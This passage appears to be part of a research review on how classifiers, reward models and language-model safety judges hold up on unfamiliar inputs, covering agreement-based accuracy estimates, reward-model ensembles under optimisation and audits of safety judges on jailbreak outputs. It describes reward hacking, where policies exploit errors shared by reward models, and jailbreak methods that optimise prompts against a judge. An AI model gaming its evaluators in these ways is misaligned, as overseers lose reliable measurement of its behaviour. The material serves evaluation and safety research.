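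The medical evidence is more limited. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type not used in training than on familiar images. Two of them had nearly identical confidence calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A similar test on photographs of skin conditions was less conclusive, because chance could explain most of the extra variation within skin types.

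### Predicting accuracy from agreement

In 2021, John Miller and colleagues found that on many image benchmarks, a classifier's accuracy on familiar inputs predicts its accuracy on new ones almost perfectly. This is compatible with the seed experiments, where validation scores looked like a poor guide to new inputs. Those experiments compared classifiers with nearly equal validation scores, whereas Miller and colleagues compared a wide range of classifiers, including poor ones. A trend that spans tens of points will still look clear if copies of a classifier differ by half a point on new inputs, but not if they differ by 66 points, as the BERT copies did.

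A developer would need labels from the new set to check whether this trend holds on it. Baek and colleagues found that agreement can often replace those labels. When models' accuracy on new inputs follows a straight line against their accuracy on familiar ones, agreement between pairs of neural networks tends to follow nearly the same line. They called this agreement-on-the-line.

The method needs several classifiers, a labelled set of familiar inputs and an unlabelled set of new ones. The developer measures how often each pair agrees on each set, then applies the probit transform, $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts each percentage into a position on the normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the mean. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. Because this stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, points that would form a curve on an ordinary scale often form a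 straight line.

Each pair of classifiers gives one point, with its familiar agreement on the horizontal axis and its new agreement on the vertical. The developer fits a line through these points:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_{\text{familiar}}) + b$$

The same slope $a$ and intercept $b$ then convert a classifier's familiar accuracy, which the developer knows, into an estimate of its new accuracy:

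$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}} \approx \Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{familiar}}) + b\big)$$

where $\Phi$ converts the result back into a percentage.

Suppose that pairs of classifiers that agree on 92% of familiar inputs agree on 79.5% of new ones, and that pairs that agree on 80% of familiar inputs agree on 64.5% of new ones. After $\Phi^{-1}$ is applied to these rates, the line through the two points has a slope of about 0.8 and an intercept of about −0.3. The same line can be used to estimate accuracy. For a classifier that is right on 90% of familiar inputs, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28. Multiplying by 0.8 and subtracting 0.3 gives 0.73, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 77% on new inputs.

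A refined version also uses how far each pair lies from the line. Suppose two classifiers are each 90% accurate on familiar inputs and agree on 92% of them. If the line predicts that they will agree on 79.5% of new inputs but they agree on only 76%, the refinement lowers the estimate of their typical accuracy on new inputs from 77% to about 73%. With at least three classifiers, there are enough pairs to solve for each one's accuracy separately.

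Baek and colleagues tested the idea on more than 20 benchmarks, using at least 150 neural networks for most of the shifts in their main results. The table shows eight of these shifts. $R^2$ measures how closely the points follow the line (1 is a perfect fit), and the last column gives the refined method's average error in percentage points.

| Shift | Accuracy line: slope, intercept | Agreement line: slope, intercept | $R^2$ of agreement line | Error |
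|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected photographs) | 0.84, −0.22 | 0.86, −0.21 | 0.997 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (newly collected photographs) | 0.77, −0.29 | 0.84, −0.23 | 0.996 | 3.9 |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 0.95, −0.31 | 0.97, −0.27 | 0.993 | 2.1 |
| Artificial fog | 0.83, −0.23 | 0.87, −0.24 | 0.996 | 1.5 |
| Artificial snow | 0.76, −0.29 | 0.77, −0.27 | 0.974 | 1.3 |
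| Satellite images | 0.95, −0.16 | 0.95, −0.12 | 0.995 | 1.3 |
| Cancer tissue | 0.37, 0.05 | 0.38, 0.08 | 0.226 | 5.5 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.70, −0.04 | 0.41, −0.09 | 0.424 | 5.0 |

The agreement line and the accuracy line are very close on most of the first six shifts. On CIFAR-10.2, however, their slopes differ by more than chance would explain, even though the agreement line fits almost perfectly. For a classifier with 90% accuracy on the familiar test, the agreement line's estimate is higher than the accuracy line's on all six shifts, by about 1 to 4.5 points.

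On images of cancer tissue and from wildlife cameras, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line, and the estimates were worse. A developer could have seen from the low $R^2$ not to trust them, which is an advantage over methods that fail without any sign. The strongest competing method, which used each classifier's stated confidence, beat the refined method on ImageNetV2 but was wrong by about 12 points on both of these harder shifts.

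Agreement is much less useful when the rate itself is taken as an estimate of accuracy. Baek and colleagues included this method as a baseline, and its average error was between 2.6 and 9 points, depending on the shift. Even on familiar inputs, it would have overestimated the accuracy of the BERT copies, which agreed with each other 93% of the time but were right only 84% of the time. The line works better because it applies the *change* in agreement to an accuracy that the developer has already measured with labels.

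Baek and colleagues found that for several other families of classifier, including random forests and nearest-neighbour methods, agreement could still form a straight line on some shifts, but with a different slope and intercept from the accuracy line. A good fit in the agreement plot therefore doesn't prove that the accuracy estimate is right.

### Classifiers fine-tuned from one pretrained model

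Most of the networks in those experiments were trained at length on the task, so their errors could diverge. Many evaluators are instead large pretrained models that have been only lightly fine-tuned. Several of them may share nearly all their weights and therefore make most of the same mistakes.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested this by fine-tuning many copies of the same pretrained model, varying one source of randomness at a time: the random weights in the last layer, the order of the training data, or which random tenth of the data was used. The experiments covered image classifiers built on CLIP (a model pretrained on images and captions) and 450 fine-tuned versions of the small language models GPT-2 Medium and OPT-125M.

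Only random last layers reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two sources of randomness, agreement still formed a line, but it lay too close to the diagonal, where agreement on new inputs equals agreement on familiar ones. The copies kept agreeing on new inputs while their accuracy fell, so the method overestimated their accuracy. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true score, so an error of 10% on a true score of 60% means an estimate of 54% or 66%.

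| What differed between copies | Corrupted images | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | Sentence pairs from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial last layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of training data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Subset of training data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

The difference was largest for the images, where the copies shared every weight except those in the last layer. It was smaller with full fine-tuning, presumably because the copies could diverge more.

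Random last layers do not fully solve the problem. The 100 BERT copies also had them, and all still failed on passive sentences. On corrupted images, even the best result has an error of nearly 15%, which could easily hide the difference between an acceptable evaluator and an unacceptable one.

Mixing classifiers from different pretrained models worked well for language. The researchers fine-tuned GPT, OPT and Llama models with up to 7 billion parameters, and found that agreement and accuracy followed nearly the same line. The refined method's error was between 1.6% and 6.3% on question answering, and below 3% on sentence pairs. These figures cover only shifts where the agreement line had an $R^2$ above 0.95, so they measure the method's error after a developer has discarded the cases that look unreliable.

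This is encouraging for panels of fine-tuned classifiers from different developers, but less so for language-model judges. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* warns that the method does not reliably predict performance when different pretrained models are used without fine-tuning. Developers usually use language-model judges this way.

Panels are also small. Three judges form only three pairs, and a line through three data points can fit well by chance. Baek and colleagues showed that a developer can get more data points by saving one network at many stages of its training. This method gave average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points on two shifts. Developers can use it only if they train the safety classifier themselves, because renting access to a finished model doesn't give them its earlier versions.

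### A spurious cue that classifiers share

A spurious cue, such as the ink marks surgeons draw around skin lesions, predicts the correct answer in the training data but not on new inputs. Classifiers that have all learned the same cue can keep agreeing after it stops predicting the answer.

Liang, Mao and colleagues studied this case in *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), using 500 classifiers on each of six image datasets. Typically, 90% of the training images came from a majority group and 10% from a minority group, while the new test set had equal numbers of each. In three datasets, a spurious cue matched the correct label in the majority group but not in the minority group. One such cue was the background, which in the majority group was indoors for cats and outdoors for dogs. In the other three datasets, the minority group was rare but without a misleading cue.

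Without a spurious cue, agreement and accuracy matched almost perfectly, as agreement-on-the-line predicts. When a cue was present, both followed curves even after the probit transform, but the agreement curve was higher, so estimating accuracy from agreement would systematically overestimate it. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers relying on the same cue and therefore making the same mistakes. They confirmed the cue's role by strengthening its correlation with the correct answer while keeping the number of training images fixed at 10,000, which made the accuracy curve bend more. In some ranges, classifiers that did better on the majority consistently did worse on the minority.

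Checking for a straight agreement line can completely fail to reveal the problem to a developer. Suppose a cue points to the correct pass/fail verdict on 90% of familiar inputs but only 50% of new ones. Three classifiers follow the cue, except that they flip their verdicts at random on 2%, 5% and 10% of inputs, respectively. Their accuracies on familiar inputs are 88.4%, 86% and 82%. The first and second classifiers agree on 93.2% of inputs, the first and third on 88.4%, and the second and third on 86%.

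On the new inputs, the pairs agree exactly as often as before, because their agreement depends only on the random flips and not on whether the cue is right. The agreement line has a slope of 1, an intercept of 0 and an $R^2$ of 1. The method therefore predicts that each classifier will be as accurate as it was on the familiar inputs, but all three are now right only half the time. Adding more classifiers of the same kind would add points to the same line and leave the prediction wrong.

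The check works better if some classifiers don't use the cue. Suppose a fourth classifier always gives the correct verdict. Its agreement with each of the others equals that classifier's accuracy, which is between 82% and 88.4% on familiar inputs but 50% on new ones. The other pairs' agreement doesn't change, so the points no longer fit one line and the developer has a reason to investigate.

The classifiers that Liang and colleagues trained fall between these two cases, since they picked up the cue to varying degrees. Their agreement pattern was visibly curved, so a careful developer who plotted it might well become suspicious. But the curve is easiest to see when minority performance is plotted against majority performance, which a developer can do only after identifying the groups. Relying on $R^2$ alone is also risky, because a gentle curve can still exceed the cutoff of 0.95. For example,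 a straight line fitted to $y = x^2$ between 0.5 and 1 has an $R^2$ of about 0.99.

A crooked agreement line is therefore a good reason to reject an estimate, but a straight line is only weak evidence that the estimate is right. Labelling a small random sample of the new set is a much stronger check. In the example with three classifiers, the method predicts that the second will be right on 86% of new inputs. A person who labelled 100 randomly chosen inputs would find that it was right on about 50, and that gap is far too large to be due to chance.

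## Experiments on reward models trained on the same preferences

In most of the classifier experiments, the new inputs came from another camera, website or collection of sentences. Reward models often undergo a more severe distribution shift, because developers use their scores to select the outputs they judge or to train the model that produces them. Several research groups have trained sets of reward models on the same preferences and measured how far they diverge under this shift.

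### How preferences become scores

Under the Bradley–Terry model, training adjusts a reward model's weights to raise the logarithm of the probability of each choice that people made:

$$\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one. Training changes the scores little when the preferred response is already ahead by 2 points, and pushes them about seven times harder when it is behind by 2 points.

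Training depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so a model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing its fit to the data. This can distort the result when developers combine several models. Suppose one model scores two answers 3 and 1, while another scores them 13 and 14. If a developer takes the lower score for each answer, the result is 3 and 1, and the second model's scores have no effect. The median has a similar problem, but the mean doesn't, because adding a constant to one model's scores shifts the mean equally for every answer to the prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

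### How optimisation changes the inputs

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose 1% of responses have a flaw, and the reward model always scores these responses above the rest. The flaw will appear in 15% of the selected responses when $n$ is 16 and in 47% when $n$ is 64. Best-of-$n$ can't make any kind of response more than $n$ times as common, so $n$ is an upper limit on the density ratio $W$ between selected and ordinary responses.

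Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit. It changes the weights of the language model (the policy) to maximise the average score minus a penalty. The penalty is a coefficient λ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from their starting values. The exact optimum multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, where r is the response's score. If λ is 0.1 and the reward model overrates a response by 1 point, that response's probability rises about 22,000-fold relative to that of an equally good response scored correctly. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it also shifts probability toward overrated responses. Raising λ keeps the policy closer to familiar outputs but prevents some real improvement.

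### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues studied how much reward models differ when only their random seeds differ. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, using a different seed each time. The seed determined the initial weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

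The models learned two of the tasks from human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between answers from an AI assistant. They learned the third from labelled examples of whether one text supports another, then scored news summaries for factual consistency. The table shows average accuracy on familiar data, with the standard deviation across the 25 models.

| Parameters | Reddit summaries | Assistant answers | Factual consistency |
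|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 86.7% ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 88.3% ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 91.3% ± 0.5 |

The paper describes reward models like these as agreeing on familiar data, but the table only shows that they are equally accurate. Two models that are each 71.4% accurate could still disagree on more than half the pairs. Eisenstein and colleagues do not report how often the models gave the same verdict on the validation pairs.

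The closest substitute is a measurement on fresh responses from the policy before any reinforcement learning. The researchers had each reward model choose the best of $n$ responses and counted how often two models chose the same one. With two responses, this is how often the models agree on which is better. The table gives the results for the largest models on Reddit summaries.

| Responses to choose from | Different pretraining seeds | Same pretraining seed | Chance |
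|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.1% | 85.9% | 50% |
| 4 | 61.8% | 74.3% | 25% |
| 16 | 40.0% | 56.7% | 6.3% |
| 64 | 26.2% | 43.3% | 1.6% |

When choosing among 16 responses, two models with different pretraining seeds made different choices more than half the time. This also held for assistant answers and at every model size. D'Amour and colleagues found the same underspecification in classifiers.

However, these figures don't show that agreement gets worse under optimisation. Agreeing on the best of 16 responses is harder than agreeing on the better of two, because there are more close contenders and a tiny difference in scores can change the winner. The paper's average scores allow a fairer comparison. When one of the largest models chose the best of 64 summaries, its average score rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Models with a different pretraining seed scored the same summaries 2.35 on average, so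 their scores reflected 76% of the gain. With the best of two summaries, the figure was also 76%. Relative to the gain, the models thus seem to have disagreed about as much under weak selection as under strong selection.

The evidence from reinforcement learning is better. During training on Reddit summaries, the researchers regularly sampled five summaries per post from the policy and had pairs of reward models rank them. The rank correlation between the models fell as training went on, especially when λ was low, and it was lower for models with different pretraining seeds. The models always ranked five summaries, so the number of options can't explain the fall. Similarity among the summaries could still explain part of it, since a trained policy may write five that are nearly alike and hard to rank consistently.

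Yuntao Bai and colleagues saw a related effect in 2022. They trained two reward models on separate parts of one preference dataset, then used one to train a policy and the other to check it. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both reward models had the same pretraining, so the experiment may have understated the problem.

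### What five-member ensembles gained

If reward models err in different ways, combining them should help. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models that had either different pretraining seeds or the same pretraining but different fine-tuning seeds. They combined the models' scores by taking the mean, the median, the lowest score, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalises disagreement.

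A larger reward model, T5-XXL, trained on the same data, evaluated the selected responses. The table shows how often it scored a selected response above one from the unoptimised policy. The results are for the largest of the reward models that selected responses, which chose from 64 summaries or 32 assistant answers.

| Rule | Summaries, fine-tuning seeds | Summaries, pretraining seeds | Answers, fine-tuning seeds | Answers, pretraining seeds |
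|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Lowest score | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

A single reward model achieved 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on answers. Every ensemble beat it, and ensembles with different pretraining seeds did better than those with different fine-tuning seeds under every rule. Penalising disagreement didn't help at this size, but it helped slightly with the smallest models on summaries, where subtracting the standard deviation raised the result for ensembles with different pretraining seeds from 72.1% to 73.1%.

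The limits of ensembles were clearer in reinforcement learning. With the smallest models, the researchers lowered λ from 0.1 to 0.01 to let the policy move further from its starting point. When a single reward model guided training, the summaries' average T5-XXL score fell from −0.40 to −1.78. At the lower λ, the score was −1.31 when training used the mean of five reward models with different fine-tuning seeds, and −0.82 when the models had different pretraining seeds. The ensembles therefore reduced over-optimisation but did not prevent it. With the largest models, the same change in λ improved the summaries by this measure, for both ensembles and single models.

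T5-XXL was trained on the same data as the models it was used to check, so it may have shared their errors. The researchers therefore used PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that had not been trained on the preference data, to compare each pair of responses in both orders. Ensembles still beat single models, but the PaLM 2 comparisons showed more over-optimisation than the T5-XXL scores did. Win rates fell as some policies moved further from their starting point, so a developer who relied only on T5-XXL would have been too optimistic about them.

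### Errors that every member shared

Ensembles barely helped with factual consistency because all their members rewarded shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which the policies had learned to write. Such summaries make fewer claims, so they are less likely to contradict the source, but they are also less useful.

Eisenstein and colleagues found similar problems in the other tasks by examining the outputs. On the assistant task, about half the responses from the policy trained with the ensemble were in list format, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human data. Policies trained with three of the five individual members also overused lists. On Reddit summaries, the policy trained with the ensemble wrote summaries twice as long as before and copied longer passages from the posts. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, but none in the preference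 data were nearly as long as the policy's.

An example shows why none of the four rules prevents this. Suppose five reward models have learned to add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for each extra sentence. Their scores differ more as a summary gets longer, but they all score the longer summary higher. Each extra sentence raises the lowest score by 0.8 and the mean minus the standard deviation by about 0.86, so the policy keeps adding sentences even under a rule that penalises disagreement.

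The models in this example agree because they all extend the same rule far beyond the data that supported it. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in practice. Ensembles often estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, and optimisation can push outputs into regions where every member makes the same wrong extrapolation.

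### Why an earlier experiment looked more favourable

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They used the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model, in place of human judgement, to define which response was better. They then trained smaller reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on its preferences for 46,000 prompts. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

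The five members of each ensemble had the same pretraining and training data, differing only in their fine-tuning seeds. The researchers combined the members' scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, neither the lowest score nor the variance penalty led to over-optimisation, even with noisy labels. The mean did when labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final result by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

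In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score or penalising variance reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably worsened the results. Coste and colleagues also found that, with noisy labels, the variance between members increased during training by about 2.5 times when the policy optimised their mean score, but by only about 20% when the policy was penalised for variance. This is direct evidence that optimisation can create disagreement and that developers can use that disagreement to constrain a policy.

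The two papers probably differ largely because one used a large reward model as the standard of truth. If that model overrated long answers or lists, the smaller ones could learn the same preference, and the experiment would count the longer answers or added lists as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and looked for strange outputs themselves, so they could find errors that their automatic evaluator shared.

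The artificial label noise was also easier to handle than a human bias. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, so the mistakes had no consistent pattern for every member to learn. But all five members can learn and exaggerate a consistent bias, such as people's slight preference for longer summaries. Taking the lowest score works only if at least one member does not overrate the response.

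The amount of training may also matter. Coste and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning for 3,000 steps, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps at each value of λ, which gave policies more opportunity to exploit weaknesses in the reward models. Training length can't fully explain the difference in results, because Coste and colleagues used far stronger selection in their best-of-n experiments.

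The papers conflict less over how to combine scores than it first seems. Penalising disagreement helped most in Coste and colleagues' experiments when labels were noisy, and in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments it helped only with small models. In both cases, the individual reward models were probably less reliable and their errors more varied. A penalty on variance is also stricter than one on standard deviation, because variance grows with the square of the gap between scores. In the example with five models that reward length, subtracting half the variance would stop the policy from adding more sentences only after it had added 50.

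### Accuracy and confidence on unfamiliar text

Like disagreement between models, a single model's confidence is a possible warning sign. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* tested whether confidence remains informative when the text changes. The researchers took a public reward model trained to judge English summaries and translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. The table shows averages across the three languages, with expected calibration error in percentage points.

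| Translated text | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5 |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8 |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0 |
| Prompts and responses | 64.4% | 19.8 |

Changing the responses did much more damage than changing the prompts. This matters because optimisation changes the responses even when the prompts stay the same.

The researchers then varied the size of the shift by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing words. When they changed a few words in the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. When they changed many words, confidence fell too, and the model became better calibrated than on familiar text. The translated responses behaved roughly like English responses with 15% of their words changed. Confidence was therefore least reliable on slightly unfamiliar text, which probably includes much of what a lightly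 optimised policy writes. The results for heavily corrupted text are harder to interpret, because it is unclear whether the original human preferences still apply to nonsense.

The same paper also tested a method for detecting unfamiliar text from the reward scores. The method gave a translated example a more suspicious score than an English one 77% of the time when both prompts and responses had changed, and 63% of the time when only prompts had. Guessing would achieve 50%, so the method would miss many shifts or raise many false alarms. The method also relies on the absolute level of the scores, which preference training leaves largely arbitrary.

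### Comparisons of newer reward models

T5 and DeBERTa, the model used in the translation experiment, are old, but newer reward models also disagree. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared ten open reward models that ranked high on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark of reward-model accuracy. Each model scored more than 7,000 possible answers to a question asking for the greatest person, thing or concept ever.

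The average Kendall correlation between two models was 0.55. This is the share of item pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so two models ordered about 78% of pairs the same way on average. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one chose "Sports bra" and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. These short answers are quite unlike the responses developers usually train reward models on, so the test is weak evidence of how much the models agree on ordinary conversations.

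The models agreed with people even less than with one another. Their average correlation with rankings from volunteers on a website was 0.29, so on average a model and the volunteers ordered about 65% of pairs the same way. Many models differed from the volunteers in some of the same ways. The volunteers ranked "Black people" around 200th, but the models ranked it 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful content may have taught models to avoid mentioning identity groups. The volunteers weren't a representative sample, so differences from their rankings aren't always errors, but the models' low ranking of "Black people" is hard to defend.

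The researchers tested a related question, using each token in the models' vocabularies on its own as the answer. Models with similar RewardBench ranks tended to order the tokens similarly. The underlying pretrained model explained some of the remaining differences.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The original language models showed the same difference before any preference training. It persisted when the researchers trained reward models on both with identical preference data and settings. This supports the older result from T5, and the pretraining of Llama and Gemma differs by much more than a random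 seed.

Reward models with nearly equal average scores can still differ on particular kinds of questions. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 100 reward models on harder questions, most of them based on prompts that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Two reward models from Skywork averaged 75.5% and 75.3%. One scored 46.3% on following precise instructions and 67.4% on questions with several correct answers, while the other scored 37.5% and 81.8%.

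A difference in accuracy between two reward models on the same pairs also sets a minimum for how often they disagree. *DualEval* (2026) scored the same human-labelled pairs with a proprietary and a public reward model. On 195 pairs of coding answers, the proprietary model was right 73.9% of the time and the public one 57.3%, so they must have chosen different answers on at least 16.6% of the pairs. On miscellaneous questions, the difference was only 6 points, so how often they disagreed is much less certain.

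Whether a benchmark predicts a reward model's usefulness depends on how developers use the model. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and performance in best-of-16 sampling. In reinforcement learning, reward models that scored from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good policies. But results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, even if the reward model scored highly. The benchmark also did not cover every kind of preference. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, found rank correlations of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning.

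Using different pretraining for each member of an ensemble makes their errors more varied, but it may also make some members less suitable for training a particular policy. Eisenstein and colleagues got good results when they used T5 reward models to train a PaLM 2 policy, so a mismatch between the reward model and the policy isn't always harmful. A developer would have to test the particular combination.

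Many ensembles still have little variety. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) uses three reward models built on the same 1.7-billion-parameter language model, each trained on a different resampling of the data, and treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Earlier evidence gives reason to doubt this measure. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving tested resampled ensembles in 2022. According to a summary in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, and asking people to label the most uncertain examples was no better than choosing examples at random. Gleave and Irving thought this was partly because all the members came from one pretrained model.

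Using different model families doesn't remove the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen model to solve school mathematics problems. Four language models from different developers judged each solution, and the reward was their average confidence that it was correct. These judges were not trained reward models. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average reward kept rising.

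This doesn't prove that all four evaluators made the same mistakes, because their average score can rise when only some of them are wrong. One of the evaluators was also the Qwen model being trained, which gave it an unusual opportunity to raise its own reward. The researchers could see the decline because the mathematics problems had known answers. On an open-ended task without human labels, they would have seen only the rising reward.

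## Audits of language-model judges on unfamiliar outputs

A reward model's familiar inputs are fairly clear, because its developers choose the preferences it learns from. Few people know what a language-model judge was trained on, so its familiar inputs are the items on which someone has compared its verdicts with human labels. Judges often agree well with people on these items. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) classed 27 of 54 judges as human-level on a set of items where two people had an average kappa of 0.80. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found a median kappa of 0.78 between judges and experts across ten studies. Results on less familiar outputs vary far more.

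### Four safety judges on adversarial outputs

Safety researchers often try to get a model to comply with harmful requests, and use a language-model judge to count how often they succeed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how well judges do this. A judge's inputs shift in several ways at once in this setting, because adversarial prompts can distort the responses, models differ in style, and some kinds of harm are harder to recognise than others.

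The researchers took 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, and used five methods to try to elicit them from four open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. People rated 6,642 of the responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted responses rated 3 or more as harmful. They compared these labels with the verdicts of four safety judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and HarmBench's own classifier.

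For the main comparison, the researchers selected 2,746 responses so that harmful and harmless ones were equally common for every model and method, so a judge that guessed would be right half the time. The judges did little better, with an average accuracy that the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the responses. When the researchers sent the requests without adversarial changes, the HarmBench classifier was right on as few as 45% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from the larger Gemma model.

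A different threshold would not have made JailJudge accurate on Llama-3.1-8B's responses. A judge that flags too many responses may still give the harmful ones higher scores, so the researchers measured the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the adversarial method. It was lowest for a method that uses a judge's feedback to improve its prompts, which is a form of optimisation against an evaluator.

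### How the choice of items affected the result

Before anyone labelled the responses, the researchers scored them all with another automatic judge, StrongREJECT, and kept only the ones it flagged as harmful. This saved a lot of money, because most attempts fail and people would otherwise have labelled obvious refusals. But it also removed the items that are easiest to judge.

Suppose a judge is right on 98% of the responses that StrongREJECT passes and 55% of those it flags. If StrongREJECT flags 10% of all responses, the judge's overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 55%, or about 94%. The same judge would score about 94% in an ordinary validation study and 55% in an audit of flagged responses.

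The selection also penalises judges that resemble StrongREJECT. An exact copy would flag every response in the audit and score 50% on the balanced subset, however accurate it was on the full set. The results are therefore good evidence that these judges add little once another judge has flagged a response, but weaker evidence that judges perform at chance on adversarial outputs in general. The audit did not test the same judges on ordinary responses with the same labelling rules, so the effect of the distribution shift can't be separated from that of the selection.

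Some of the paper's counts are inconsistent. It gives the number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442, although the two batches it describes add up to 6,642. More seriously, it reports 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total, when they would be 22%. The paper also reports that higher harm ratings were rarer, which suggests that 22% is right. If so, StrongREJECT was wrong about nearly four in five of the responses it flagged.

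The judges' standards may also have differed from the human labellers'. The labellers rated whether a model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked, so a judge that required usable instructions would have scored poorly. All four judges come from papers published in 2024, and newer models may do better.

### When the safety judges agreed

The audit measured agreement with a concordance score. If a share $p$ of the judges call a response harmful, its score is one minus the entropy of the votes:

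$$S = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With four judges, a unanimous vote scores 1, a 3–1 vote scores 0.19, and an even split scores 0, so a single dissenting judge lowers the score sharply. If half the responses for one behaviour get unanimous votes and the other half get 3–1 votes, their mean score is about 0.59.

The researchers compared mean concordance with mean accuracy for each of the 100 behaviours and found no reliable relationship. On several behaviours, the judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. The judges' average scores didn't clearly correlate with the human ratings either.

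The researchers used a leave-one-out test to measure how much the judges' errors overlapped. They set one judge aside, found the responses that the other three all got wrong, and measured the remaining judge's accuracy on them. For three of the four judges, accuracy fell from 54% to 17%, from 59% to 30% and from 51% to 23%. If the errors had been independent, accuracy would have stayed about the same.

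A shared tendency to flag too many responses could produce a drop like the one in the audit, even if the judges share no subtler misunderstanding. Suppose half the responses are harmful and each of four judges flags 90% of responses at random. Each judge is right 50% of the time. Three judges will all miss a harmful response only 0.1% of the time, but they will all wrongly flag a harmless one 73% of the time. Nearly every response that all three get wrong is therefore harmless, and the fourth judge is right on only about 10% of them. Raising the judges' thresholds would fix this problem only if their scores separated harmful responses from harmless ones, and JailJudge's scores mostly did not.

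The researchers also collected 971 responses on which at most one of the four judges was right. If these came from the same 2,746 responses, they make up 35% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced about a quarter. New judges can be tested on this collection. A second collection contains the 41 behaviours that were easiest to judge, on which average accuracy was 70%. The researchers chose those behaviours by comparing the judges with human labels, so the improvement doesn't show that a developer could find reliable items by looking for agreement among judges.

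### The same judges on three benchmarks

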